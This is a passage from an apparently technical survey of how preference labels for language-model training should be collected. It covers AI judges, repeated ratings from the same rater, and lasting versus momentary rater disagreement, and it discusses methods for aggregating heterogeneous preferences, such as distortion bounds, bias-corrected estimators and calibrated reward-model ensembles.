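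As with reward models, a more accurate judge does not always lead to a better language model. *AIR* (2025) compared a reward model that scored 94.3 on RewardBench with a general language model that scored 84.0. Language models trained with DPO on the lower-scoring judge's labels did 1.4 points better on average. In *EditScore* (2025), a study of image editing, GPT-5 gave more accurate labels than GPT-4.1, but a reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels led to slightly better edits, even when GPT-5 did the final scoring. *EditScore* attributes this to the wider spread of GPT-4.1's scores, which gave a stronger signal about what to change. The differences were about 1%.

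### Asking the same judge again

Because each answer from an AI judge costs little, a developer may want to ask it about the same comparison ten times and take a majority vote. This is a same-rater repeat, since every answer comes from the same model. The answers can differ because language models choose words partly at random, but the vote doesn't remove the judge's biases, such as a preference for long responses.

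Results for J1, a family of AI judges, show that repeating a judgement can add little accuracy. Liu and colleagues list J1's accuracy on comparisons with a verifiable correct answer, for a single judgement and for a majority vote of 32. The last column gives the accuracy a vote of 32 would have if errors were independent and all comparisons were equally hard.

| Judge | One judgement | Majority of 32 | Majority of 32 with independent errors |
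|---|---|---|---|
| J1, 8 billion parameters | 59.2% | 61.9% | About 85% |
| J1, 70 billion parameters | 72.9% | 73.7% | More than 99% |

The larger judge gained less than one percentage point from 31 additional answers. On most of the comparisons it gets wrong, it must give the wrong answer more often than the right one, so adding votes does not correct the error.

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much correlated answers are worth. If the errors of any two labels on the same comparison have correlation ρ, then k labels reduce random variation as much as

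$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose ρ is 0.6 for repeated answers from one judge and 0.2 for different people. Ten answers from the judge are then worth 1.6 independent labels, and no number of answers is worth more than 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7. Three people are worth 2.1. These correlations are only illustrative, and a developer would have to measure them on comparisons with trusted answers. People can also share errors, so the advantage of human raters depends on how varied they are.

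Repeated answers are still somewhat useful when the random part is large. *RRC* (2026) uses an AI judge's votes to build rewards for reinforcement learning, and accuracy rose steadily with the number of votes, though by less each time. *AIR*, however, got better results by having the judge score each response directly and only once, always choosing its most probable words, than by combining judgements in more elaborate ways.

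Using several different judges reduces the effect of each one's own biases. Tamber and colleagues tested four leading models as judges. Without human notes, the models agreed only moderately about leaks (average kappa 0.47), so they did not simply repeat one another's errors. But models trained on similar data can share biases. The language-model checks that raised Skywork's score by only 0.1 points already combined repeated answers from each model with votes across several models.

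## Telling rater error from lasting disagreement

A second human label on a comparison can reveal a mistake or a different view, and how subjective the task is determines which is more common. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) places labeling tasks on a spectrum. At one end, raters disagree because of lapses in attention or unclear guidelines, and the developer can fix the mistakes or the guidelines. At the other, raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, and their disagreement is worth recording. Judgements of chatbot responses can fall anywhere between the two, so a developer has to measure where a task lies.

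### How often raters split, and why

Zhang and colleagues examined the individual labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which both have several raters per comparison. They called a comparison diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of comparisons diverged, as did 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all comparisons in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

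These rates alone don't show that raters want different things. Suppose every comparison had a right answer and each of four raters independently missed it 12% of the time. All four would agree on 60% of comparisons and split on the other 40%, about the same share as in MultiPref.

The researchers therefore looked for the causes of the splits. They listed ten causes based on 100 diverging comparisons from each dataset, and three of the researchers then coded 50 more from each. A split can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

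| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
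| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" has several valid readings. In one response the model describes itself as a database server, and in the other it shows a command prompt and waits for input. The last row covers false statements and other faults in the responses, which some raters may miss or take less seriously than others do.

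Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error, but the coding only partly supports this. The three coders agreed moderately well, with kappa just under 0.6, but they inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask any rater to judge again. Two responses to one prompt often differ in length, so a coder could attribute a disagreement to length when a careless click caused it. The table shows that raters had plausible reasons to differ, though they might still have changed their answers if asked again.

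### How reward models score split comparisons

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on both datasets and tested them on 500 held-out comparisons from each. One kind of model learned to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, which run from 1 to 5. When trained on combined ratings, it scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart if raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 if most called a tie. The average gap was 1.22 on diverging comparisons and 1.34 where raters strongly preferred opposite responses. The model therefore favoured one response almost as clearly when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

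The earlier calculation with soft labels showed that training on every label should narrow the score gap for split comparisons. On MultiPref, it narrowed the gap for agreed comparisons too. When raters agreed, a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes gave the winner an average probability of 79%, and one trained on all the labels gave it 67%. Neither model's score gaps distinguished split comparisons from agreed ones. In both models, a random split comparison had a smaller gap than a random agreed one less than half the time. Keeping all the labels prevents inflated scores, but the reward model must also learn to recognise which comparisons divide people.

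The researchers did better with reward models that predict a spread of scores for each response. The best model ranked the diverging comparison as more divisive 62% of the time on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2. On MultiPref, it predicted individual raters' choices no less accurately. A developer could train such a model on comparisons with several raters and use it to flag the other comparisons where raters would probably disagree, although many of the flags would be wrong at these rates.

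### Three explanations for an even split

Suppose half of all raters choose response A and half choose B. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show that at least three situations would produce this split. Everyone may be unsure and lean either way by chance. There may be two camps, each certain of its choice. Or everyone may prefer not to choose, perhaps because the responses are equally good or the prompt leaves out something important, and pick at random only because the form requires an answer.

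Adding raters cannot show which of these explanations is correct. In all three, each new rater has a 50% chance of choosing A, so an even split is expected whether there are ten labels or 1,000. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test that uses only these labels to tell two such situations apart must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

They describe each comparison with three numbers. Count a label for A as +1 and a label for B as −1, and let m be the average label a given rater would give if asked many times. Then μ is the average of m across raters, and τ is its variance, which measures lasting disagreement. The third number, α, is the share of answers that would be neither A nor B if raters had that option. Forced choices reveal μ but not the other two, which can take any values from zero upward that satisfy

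$$\alpha + |\mu| \le 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \tau + \alpha + \mu^2 \le 1$$

For example, if 70% of labels favour A, μ is 0.4. The labels could come from a population in which 70% always want A and 30% always want B, which gives τ = 0.84 and α = 0. They could also come from a population in which 40% always want A and the other 60% would rather not choose and pick each option half the time when forced, which gives τ = 0.24 and α = 0.6.

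The theorem applies to labels without rater identities. A developer who records which rater gave each label can also look for raters' habits, if each rater has given many labels and the developer has some idea of which comparisons are alike.

### Asking the same rater again

Same-rater repeats can measure τ for a single comparison. Two labels, each +1 or −1, differ with probability (1 − E)/2, where E is the average of their product. For two different raters, E is μ². For two independent answers from the same rater, it is the average of m², which equals μ² + τ. Subtracting one rate of disagreement from the other gives

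$$D_{\text{different raters}} - D_{\text{same rater}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

The table applies this to four comparisons on which half of the labels favour A.

| Situation | Two raters disagree | A rater changes the answer | τ | Would rather not choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is unsure | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| Two camps, each rater slips 10% of the time | 50% | 18% | 0.64 | 0% |
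| Nobody wants to choose | 50% | 50% | 0 | 100% |

The same arithmetic works for uneven splits. If 80% of labels favour A, two raters disagree 32% of the time. If raters change their own answers 12% of the time, the difference is 20 percentage points and τ is 0.4. Five eighths of the disagreement between raters would then last, and the rest would vary from one occasion to the next.

A high τ can arise because raters interpret the instructions differently, even if they share the same values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each would give the same answer if asked again. More labels would only measure this disagreement more precisely, but clearer instructions could remove it.

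### Letting raters decline to choose

Asking raters the same question again cannot distinguish those who are unsure from those who would rather not choose, since both groups change their answers half the time in the table. If raters can abstain, the share who do so measures α directly. A single abstain button combines ties with responses that cannot be compared, so Saravanan and colleagues also consider a separate answer for each. Forced choices would have hidden the ties that most raters declared on some of the MultiPref comparisons Zhang and colleagues tested.

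The results so far assume that raters who would rather not choose toss a fair coin when forced to. If they lean toward one side instead, forced choices can create a majority that doesn't exist. Suppose 40% of raters would rather not choose, and the rest are evenly divided between a long and a short response. If the reluctant raters pick the long one 80% of the time, it gets 62% of the labels, which a developer would read as a clear preference for length. When the lean is unknown, we can no longer estimate even μ from forced choices.

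### A small calibration subset

A developer doesn't need to collect repeats and abstentions on every comparison. Saravanan and colleagues propose using ordinary forced choices as the main source of labels and collecting same-rater repeats on a smaller calibration subset. The developer can also offer an abstain option on that subset.

They also calculate how many labels are enough to sort comparisons into three groups. If α is above a chosen threshold, the developer should ask for more information or refrain from picking a winner. If α is low and τ is above its threshold, the disagreement is lasting, and otherwise the developer can treat it as error. Let Γ be the smallest distance between any true value and its threshold, Q the number of comparisons, and δ the acceptable chance of any mistake. Each comparison then needs at most

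$$n_R = \frac{32}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}, \qquad n_B = \frac{128}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}, \qquad n_A = \frac{2}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}$$

where n_R counts same-rater pairs, n_B forced choices from different raters, and n_A labels with an abstain option. With one comparison, Γ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 3,830 pairs, 15,320 forced choices and 240 labels with the option. The total is 23,220 labels, more than three quarters of a 30,000-label budget, for a single comparison.

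These numbers are sufficient, but fewer labels may be enough. In simulations with 360 comparisons, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 forced choices per comparison and between 2 and 64 repeat pairs, with as many abstain-option labels as pairs. Only the combination of all three kinds of data reliably identified all three groups. The simulated raters followed the theorem's assumptions exactly, so the simulations check the mathematics but don't show how real people behave. And 512 labels per comparison is far more than any developer would buy.

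A calibration subset is affordable if the developer studies kinds of comparisons instead of individual ones. The identity also holds for averages, so each comparison in the subset can contribute just one pair of labels from the same rater and one from different raters. With 30,000 labels, a developer could set aside 500 randomly chosen comparisons and collect four labels on each:

1. One rater makes a forced choice.
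2. The same rater judges the comparison again after a delay.
3. A second rater makes a forced choice.
4. A third rater judges it with the option to abstain.

This uses 2,000 labels and leaves 28,000 for comparisons with one label each. Suppose different raters disagree on 27% of the 500 comparisons, and raters change their own answers on 12%. The average τ is then 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.05 if many raters take part. More than half of the disagreement is lasting, so a majority vote would mostly discard views rather than errors. If raters changed their own answers on 25%, nearly all of the disagreement would be momentary, and the earlier calculations about repeated labels and accuracy would apply.

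The subset can also be divided, for example into factual questions and requests for advice. But with only 50 comparisons of each kind, the standard error rises to about 0.16, which is too large to tell most tasks apart.

### Are repeat answers independent?

The identity requires a rater's second answer to be a fresh judgement. A rater who remembers the first answer and copies it will look more certain than they are. If a share r of repeats are copies, the estimate of τ becomes

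$$\tau + r\,(1-\mu^2-\tau)$$

If every rater is unsure about a comparison and 40% of repeat answers are copies of the first, the true τ is 0 but the estimate is 0.4. The developer would then wrongly infer lasting disagreement. Waiting longer before repeating the comparison reduces copying but gives raters time to change their minds, and under the identity those changes count as momentary error.

An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that raters remember little about their choices. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot responses and then explained each choice on a new page. Four times per person, the page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. If people so rarely notice a swap right after choosing, they are unlikely to remember many of their choices two weeks later.

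The experiment does not directly test repeat answers, though. Participants saw only one response on the second page, and failing to notice a swap is different from choosing differently when shown both responses again. Some participants who missed a swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they had kept part of the memory. Wu also cites research in which people chose between faces and a swapped choice influenced their later choices. Explaining a choice may therefore affect the next answer, a possible drawback of asking for written reasons when the same rater will see the comparison again.

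The order of the responses also matters, because a rater who tends to pick whichever response is on the left will look consistent when a comparison is repeated in the same order. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then scored some pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. Every repeat was within one point of the original score. Agreement between raters was much weaker, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37 for overall similarity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This pattern fits lasting differences between raters, but one point is a wide margin on a five-point scale, and the raters were scoring similarity rather than preference.

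A developer can check whether raters are copying their earlier answers from memory by varying the delay before repeating a comparison. If raters repeat their answers 90% of the time after an hour, 80% after three days and 80% after two weeks, memory probably explains much of the early consistency but little of what remains after three days.

### How consistent raters are

Few preference datasets include repeat judgments by the same rater, so there is little direct evidence on consistency. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one of the few measurements for comparisons of responses. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time.

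| First answer | Comparisons repeated | Same response preferred again |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 75 | 68.0% |

This is low for questions that people had asked themselves. If all the changes were reversals, a rater would change sides 32% of the time. Two raters judging the same comparison can disagree at most half the time on average, so τ could be no higher than 0.36, and most of any disagreement would be momentary. But participants could answer "about the same", and the 32% appears to include switches to that answer. With only ten people, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Each participant also judged different questions, so these data can't show how much different raters would disagree.

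The gap between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance, since there were so few comparisons, but it is plausible. The researchers trusted it enough to train and test their reward model only on strong preferences. Wu's results suggest why unstable labels on close comparisons are a concern. Reversing 30% of the labels in a preference dataset nearly destroyed the reward model's signal when those labels were on the closest comparisons, but left it largely intact when they were on the clearest ones. Asking the same rater again may therefore be most useful on comparisons where the first answer was "slightly better".

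Individual raters are also inconsistent when they score single texts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* covers two datasets in which people scored items from 0 to 100 or on a similar scale. In PRISM, a set of conversations with chatbots, when the same rater scored two near-identical exchanges, the scores were at least 15 points apart in 20% of pairs. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 44 repeats of identical exchanges and attributed 57% of them to the rater having no real preference. They selected these 44 because the scores differed, so the figure is not an estimate of how often raters lack a preference.

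In PluriHarms, raters scored how harmful prompts are, and they gave scores more than 30 points apart to 17% of prompt pairs with the same meaning but different wording. Inconsistent raters also tended to rate prompts as less harmful. Part of this link may be a side effect of the scale, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, so a consistency filter can shift the result as well as remove errors.

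### Checks that avoid asking twice

Some checks avoid the memory problem by never repeating a comparison. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes testing whether a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The three labels cover different pairs, so they also add to the training data. But a rater who chooses at random produces a contradictory cycle only a quarter of the time, so it takes many sets of three to identify such a rater. The paper sets out the theory and leaves testing to later work.

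Other methods analyze which raters disagree with each other. Chew and colleagues split the variation in labels into item difficulty, raters' stable tendencies, and patterns of agreement between particular raters. In their case study, stable tendencies and consistent alignments between raters were the main sources of disagreement, more than ambiguous items. This analysis requires raters who label many of the same items, which single labeling does not provide.

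*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that uses information about raters' backgrounds to remove labels that look like noise while keeping disagreements that follow differences between groups. On synthetic data, it recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of combining raters' labels. Differences in taste that cut across the recorded groups could still look like noise. For example, a preference for short replies might have little to do with age or nationality. Having the same rater repeat comparisons can detect such differences without the developer having to guess which groups matter.

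## People who want different things

If much of the disagreement between raters is lasting, the developer has to decide how many people to ask and how many labels to collect from each. Collecting one label each from more people gives a better estimate of how many prefer each response. Collecting more labels from the same people can show how strongly each person prefers one response, which also affects the average benefit.

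### A response that loses the vote but does more good

Suppose utility measures how much a person gets out of a response, on a scale from 0 to 1. Response A gives 60% of users 0.3 more utility than response B, while B gives the other 40% 0.6 more than A. B's average utility is therefore higher by 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.06.

Each user picks according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the utility difference multiplied by a factor β that sets how reliably people pick the response they prefer. With β = 5, users who prefer A pick it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹·⁵), or 82%, and users who prefer B pick it 95% of the time. A's share of the labels is

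$$0.6 \times 0.818 + 0.4 \times 0.047 = 0.51$$

so B gets only 49%, although it does more good. The logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. The strong preference is twice as large as the mild one, but it lifts a response's share only 45 points above an even split, compared with 32 points for the mild one.

Collecting one label each from more users only makes the 51% more precise. A population in which everyone prefers A by less than 0.01 would produce the same figure, and in that population A really is better on average. With single labels the two populations produce identical data, so no method can be right about both, however many users take part. Asking each user twice distinguishes them, because a user gives the same answer both times 78% of the time in the first population and only 50% in the second.

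### How far standard methods can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss with a ratio called distortion. It is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a training method delivers, for the least favourable population and with unlimited data. If each user gives one label, no method can guarantee a distortion below

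$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

At β = 5 this is 2.53, so the method may deliver less than 40% of the best average utility.

The proof uses a small group with a strong preference. For example, suppose 20% of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from any other. The remaining 80% get 0 from the special response and 0.1 from every other. At β = 5, every response, including the special one, wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, so the labels look like coin tosses. The special response has an average utility of 0.20, against 0.08 for the others, but with 1,000 responses to choose from, the developer has almost no chance of finding it.

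Standard methods can do worse than this limit. A reward model fitted with one Bradley–Terry formula gives the highest score to the response that wins most often against the other responses in the data. Gölz and colleagues prove that the resulting distortion is at most the square of the limit, or 6.4 at β = 5, if training can move the language model any distance from its starting point. If the model has to stay close to that point, as it does in practice, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

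This happens when the comparisons use different responses from the ones the model can learn to write. Suppose nearly all comparisons set A or B against another response, C, which the language model almost never produces. The reward model then fits the scores of A and B to their results against C, and may put A and B in the wrong order. Training cannot move the model far enough to reach C, so the order of A and B decides what the model does. DPO has the same problem. Nash learning from human feedback instead trains the language model to win at least half of its comparisons against any other model within the permitted distance. Nash learning reaches the limit of 2.53 in all of these settings.

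These are worst cases, and in many populations single labels are enough. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) proves that the majority's choice also has the higher average utility if individual preferences are spread symmetrically around their mean. The example with A and B breaks this condition, because a large group leans slightly one way and a smaller group leans strongly the other.

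Even under symmetry, the usual logarithmic penalty can distort the result. Aouad and colleagues show that, for normally distributed features, the fitted reward is a weighted average of people's preferences in which less predictable people count for more. The weight depends on p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person picks a given response. In the example, p(1 − p) is 0.149 for the mild users and 0.045 for the strong ones. Aouad and colleagues propose training the reward model to minimise the number of comparisons it puts in the wrong order. In tests on simulated people modelled on real users, this cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8% of comparisons, without extra labels. This method would still choose A in the example.

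### Asking the same person several times

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many labels each user must give on the same task to rank language models by average utility. The mathematics also applies to two responses. If the average utilities differ by at least Δ, the necessary number grows in proportion to log(1/Δ), and their methods need no more than that.

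If p is a user's probability of picking A, data with d labels per user determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d across the population. The user's utility difference is proportional to the log-odds of p, which no polynomial matches exactly. Two populations can therefore agree on all d averages and still have different winners, as the two populations above did for d = 1. The largest gap that can stay hidden this way shrinks roughly exponentially as d grows, so the number of labels needed per user grows logarithmically.

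The obvious method estimates each user's utility difference separately and averages the estimates. Since true differences lie between −1 and 1, the method cuts off estimates at those limits, which pulls the strongest preferences toward zero. Adding users does not remove this bias, and the number of labels needed per user grows as 1/Δ².

A better method gives a user who picks A in W of d labels the score

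$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(H_W - H_{d-W}\right), \qquad H_j = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1j$$

with H₀ = 0. With five labels and β = 5, a user who picks A every time scores 0.457, a 4–1 split scores 0.217 and a 3–2 split scores 0.067. A unanimous user therefore counts almost seven times as much as one who splits 3–2, while a plain count of the labels would make it five times. In the example, this extra weight is just enough to put B ahead with five labels per user, but not with four.

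Five labels per user is still a poor use of the budget. B leads by only 0.003 on the average score, so putting the result two standard errors from zero would take about 75,000 users. With ten labels per user, B leads by 0.021 and about 1,500 users are enough. The total falls from about 375,000 labels to 15,000 because repeated labels reduce a bias that adding users does not. Even so, this one pair of responses would use half of a 30,000-label budget.

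Aiyer and Shao's other method often stops much earlier. It starts from the identity

$$u_A-u_B=\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}$$

where u_A and u_B are the user's utilities. The term p^k is the probability that the user's first k labels all favour A. The developer can estimate each term by checking whether the first k labels are unanimous, adding 1/k if they all favour A and subtracting 1/k if they all favour B. The sum has infinitely many terms, so the method draws a random number of labels for each user and stops there. To compensate for the missing terms, it divides each term by the probability of getting that far. With a suitable cap, the remaining bias is negligible, and the average number of labels per user stays constant however small Δ is.

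That constant depends heavily on β. Without a cap, the average number of labels must exceed 1 + e^β, which is about 4 at β = 1 but about 150 at β = 5. When people choose very consistently, it takes a long run of labels to distinguish a strong preference from a very strong one.

The experiments used β = 1. In one, Aiyer and Shao sorted Chatbot Arena prompts into 30 groups, fitted separate Bradley–Terry scores in each group, and chose five language models. They rescaled the scores so that neighbouring models differed by 0.005 in average utility, then gradually shifted from the real mix of prompts to one designed to mislead the obvious method. The table shows how many labels per user and task each method needed to rank the models correctly with unlimited users.

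| Method | Real mix of prompts | Most misleading mix |
|---|---|---|
| Average of separate estimates | 1 | 96 |
| Estimates corrected for bias | 16 | 16 |
| Scores based on H | 1 | 4 |
| Random stopping | 1 | At most 4, 1.8 on average |

With the real mix, one label per comparison was enough for three of the four methods. This held until the mix was nine tenths of the way to the most misleading one. Single labels may therefore rarely fail in practice, although the researchers set the average utilities themselves.

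Ranking the models correctly from a limited number of users is much harder. On the misleading mix, with 32 labels for each sampled user and task, the scores based on H gave the correct ranking in 60% of simulations with 100,000 samples and in nearly all simulations with a million. A million samples would mean collecting 32 million labels to separate models that differ by only 0.005.

Repeats also fail if users copy their first answers from memory, because every preference then looks equally strong and A comes out ahead again.

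### Linking labels and offering more choices

A developer with thousands of comparisons cannot buy ten labels for each. The developer can instead learn about people's tastes from their labels on different comparisons, which requires a record of who gave each label.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that anonymous labels cannot reveal which response has the higher average utility, for any formula in which the probability of a choice changes smoothly with utility. Practical estimation methods cannot even recover from these labels how much utility differences vary between people. But if the developer knows which pairs of labels came from the same person, they can train a model to predict how often one person would favour particular responses in two comparisons. This gives an estimate of the variation, which the developer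 can use to correct DPO. The method needs at least two labels per rater and a record of which labels came from the same person, but no additional labels.

In one example, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 4/3, compared with 1 for medium ones. Yet medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons, so DPO favours a length that nobody strongly wants. In a small simulation with a similar conflict, the corrected version of DPO moved toward the responses with the highest average utility.

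If every comparison has a label from every type of user, the developer can recover average utility exactly by training only on unanimous comparisons. In the example with A and B, two users, one from each side, both pick A 3.9% of the time and both pick B 17.4% of the time. When they agree, the odds are 4.5 to 1 in favor of B. The logarithm of those odds is 1.5, which is β times the difference between 0.6 and 0.3, so the method weighs the two preferences correctly. However, the users disagree on 79% of comparisons, and training discards those labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of user, no penalty that trains the language model directly can use the split comparisons and still recover average utility exactly.

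Shirali and colleagues tested the approach on Anthropic's data with three simulated types of user who preferred responses of different lengths. Agreement with average utility rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. The comparison wasn't at equal cost, because the simulation kept drawing labels until all three types agreed. For practical use, they suggest a cheaper method: train a reward model for each type of user, average the scores, and relabel the data with those averages.

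Another option is to ask each user to choose among three responses instead of two. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) studies reward models that are weighted sums of features. If half of all users like a feature and the other half dislike it equally strongly, every pair of responses gets an even split, exactly as if nobody cared about the feature. One three-way choice from each user can reveal the difference. Suppose the responses have a low, medium and high level of detail, and each step up raises the score by 2 for half the users and lowers it by 2 for the other half. The low-detail and high-detail responses then get 44% of the choices each, and the medium one gets 12%. If nobody cared about detail, each would get a third.

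This result assumes unlimited users, responses that vary enough, and no link between a user's tastes and the responses shown. In a simulation with three personalities, two of them opposed, each user gave one answer. Having users choose among three responses raised the trained models' accuracy from 52% to 58% for one opposed personality and from 55% to 58% for the other, but lowered it from 65% to 63% for the third. When the true personalities were known during training, accuracy reached 71% to 77%. The simulation did not account for the extra time a person needs to read three responses.

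Chidambaram and colleagues point out that ordinary comparisons can also reveal a person's tastes if that person labels enough varied pairs, but a reward model with thousands of weights would need thousands of labels per person. They avoid this by assuming that users fall into a few types. Their method alternates between estimating each rater's type and training a language model for each type, much as the Dawid–Skene method alternates between estimating the correct answers and estimating each rater's error rates.

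### Matching the spread of views

A developer can also try to reproduce the spread of views instead of finding one best response. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, which trains on soft labels, does this with a group of weighted reward models. The group is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the weighted share of reward models that score A higher equals the share of people who prefer A. If 60% of people prefer A, reward models with 60% of the total weight should score A higher.

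The training method builds the group one model at a time:

1. Train a reward model on the share of raters who chose each response.
2. For every comparison, calculate how far the group's current share is from the raters' share.
3. Train another reward model to predict these remaining errors.
4. Add it to the group, readjust all the weights, and return to step 2.

Developers don't need rater identities, and the group of reward models can be small. A number of models proportional to 1/ε is enough to bring the average squared error below ε, although finding a perfect group is computationally intractable in general. The researchers also prove that a developer can remove reward models that represent extreme views with a limited loss of accuracy.

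They tested the method on four datasets with more than one label per comparison.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Average labels per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries) | 3,217 | 7.56 |
| PersonalLLM (labels from models) | 263,256 | 10 |

On all four, groups of two to four reward models matched the raters' shares on new prompts better than any single reward model that gives its whole vote to one response. The improvement levelled off at around six models. Such a single model is easy to beat because its squared error is at least 0.16 on every comparison that splits 60 to 40. A single Bradley–Terry model could match that split by predicting a 60% chance, but it would still train only one language model. The reward models in a group ranked responses differently, so they could train several language models with distinct styles.

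Few labels per comparison make the target noisy. If 60% of people prefer A, the share among four raters has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4/4 = 0.06, and even a perfect group appears to have that much error. But *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proves that this noise adds the same amount to every group's expected error, so it does not change which group is best. The proof works for any number of labels, including one. One label per comparison could therefore also train such a group, and a small pilot of repeated labels could be used to estimate how much of the measured error is noise.

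Matching the shares on every pair does not guarantee matching the shares when people choose among more responses, because many different populations produce the same shares on pairs but can differ in how often people would put a given response first among several. The researchers suggest collecting rankings or choices from larger sets, which fits the argument for collecting choices among three responses.

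### Whose labels, and on which responses

All these methods learn about the people who gave the labels. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited raters to cover a wide range of views. So did Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, but the two datasets divided their labels differently.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
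|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 | 5 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |

PRISM recruited its raters through an online platform. They described their background and values, then talked to language models about topics of their choice or about contested issues. *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the data to personalise models, reports that the British and American samples had 300 people each and matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The other 900 participants came from 73 countries, which gives the dataset breadth, but most of these national samples are far too small to represent their countries' populations.

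Community Alignment recruited raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Its shared prompts show how opinions of the same responses vary, and its larger number of labels per person shows more about individual tastes. Raters chose among four responses instead of two, which can also reveal more about how preferences vary.

With 30,000 labels, a developer could recruit about 1,500 people at 20 labels each or about 450 at 67 each. If raters' overall tendencies have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the rater term in the variance formula alone gives a standard error of 0.26 points with the larger group and 0.47 with the smaller one. Both are small, so the smaller group is enough for estimating an overall average. It is a problem if the developer wants separate results for countries or minorities, since one that makes up 5% of the population would contribute only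 about 22 people.

The choice of responses matters as well. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had 15,000 people in the five countries choose among responses selected to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. People's choices varied widely within every country. Ordinary English responses from 21 language models matched only 41% of people's preferences. Four responses sampled from one model included at least one with traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking the model to write four responses reflecting diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

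More raters cannot reveal a preference for something that none of the responses offers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested this by training models toward particular values with different sets of responses to PRISM's prompts. The fine-tuned models beat the original about half the time when the responses came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 models, and about 70% to 90% of the time when the responses were deliberately varied. A language model both labeled the responses and judged the results, so the experiment isolates the effect of the responses but doesn't measure what people thought of the trained models. Asking for varied responses costs almost nothing compared with human labels, so a developer who wants to learn how people differ should probably do that before paying for more raters.

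### Majority, average or variety

The targets lead to different behaviour even when the developer knows everyone's preferences. The table shows the result of applying each target to the example with A and B. Each person's gain is measured relative to the response that person likes less.

| What the model does | People who get the response they prefer | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives A (majority) | 60% | 0.18 |
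| Always gives B (average utility) | 40% | 0.24 |
| Gives A 60% of the time, at random | 52% | 0.20 |
| Gives each person the preferred response | 100% | 0.42 |

The majority view is the easiest target to measure, because it needs only one label per person and no information about how strongly anyone feels. People also know majority rule from politics and can check the result. But the majority can overrule the same minority on every prompt, even when most of the majority hardly cares.

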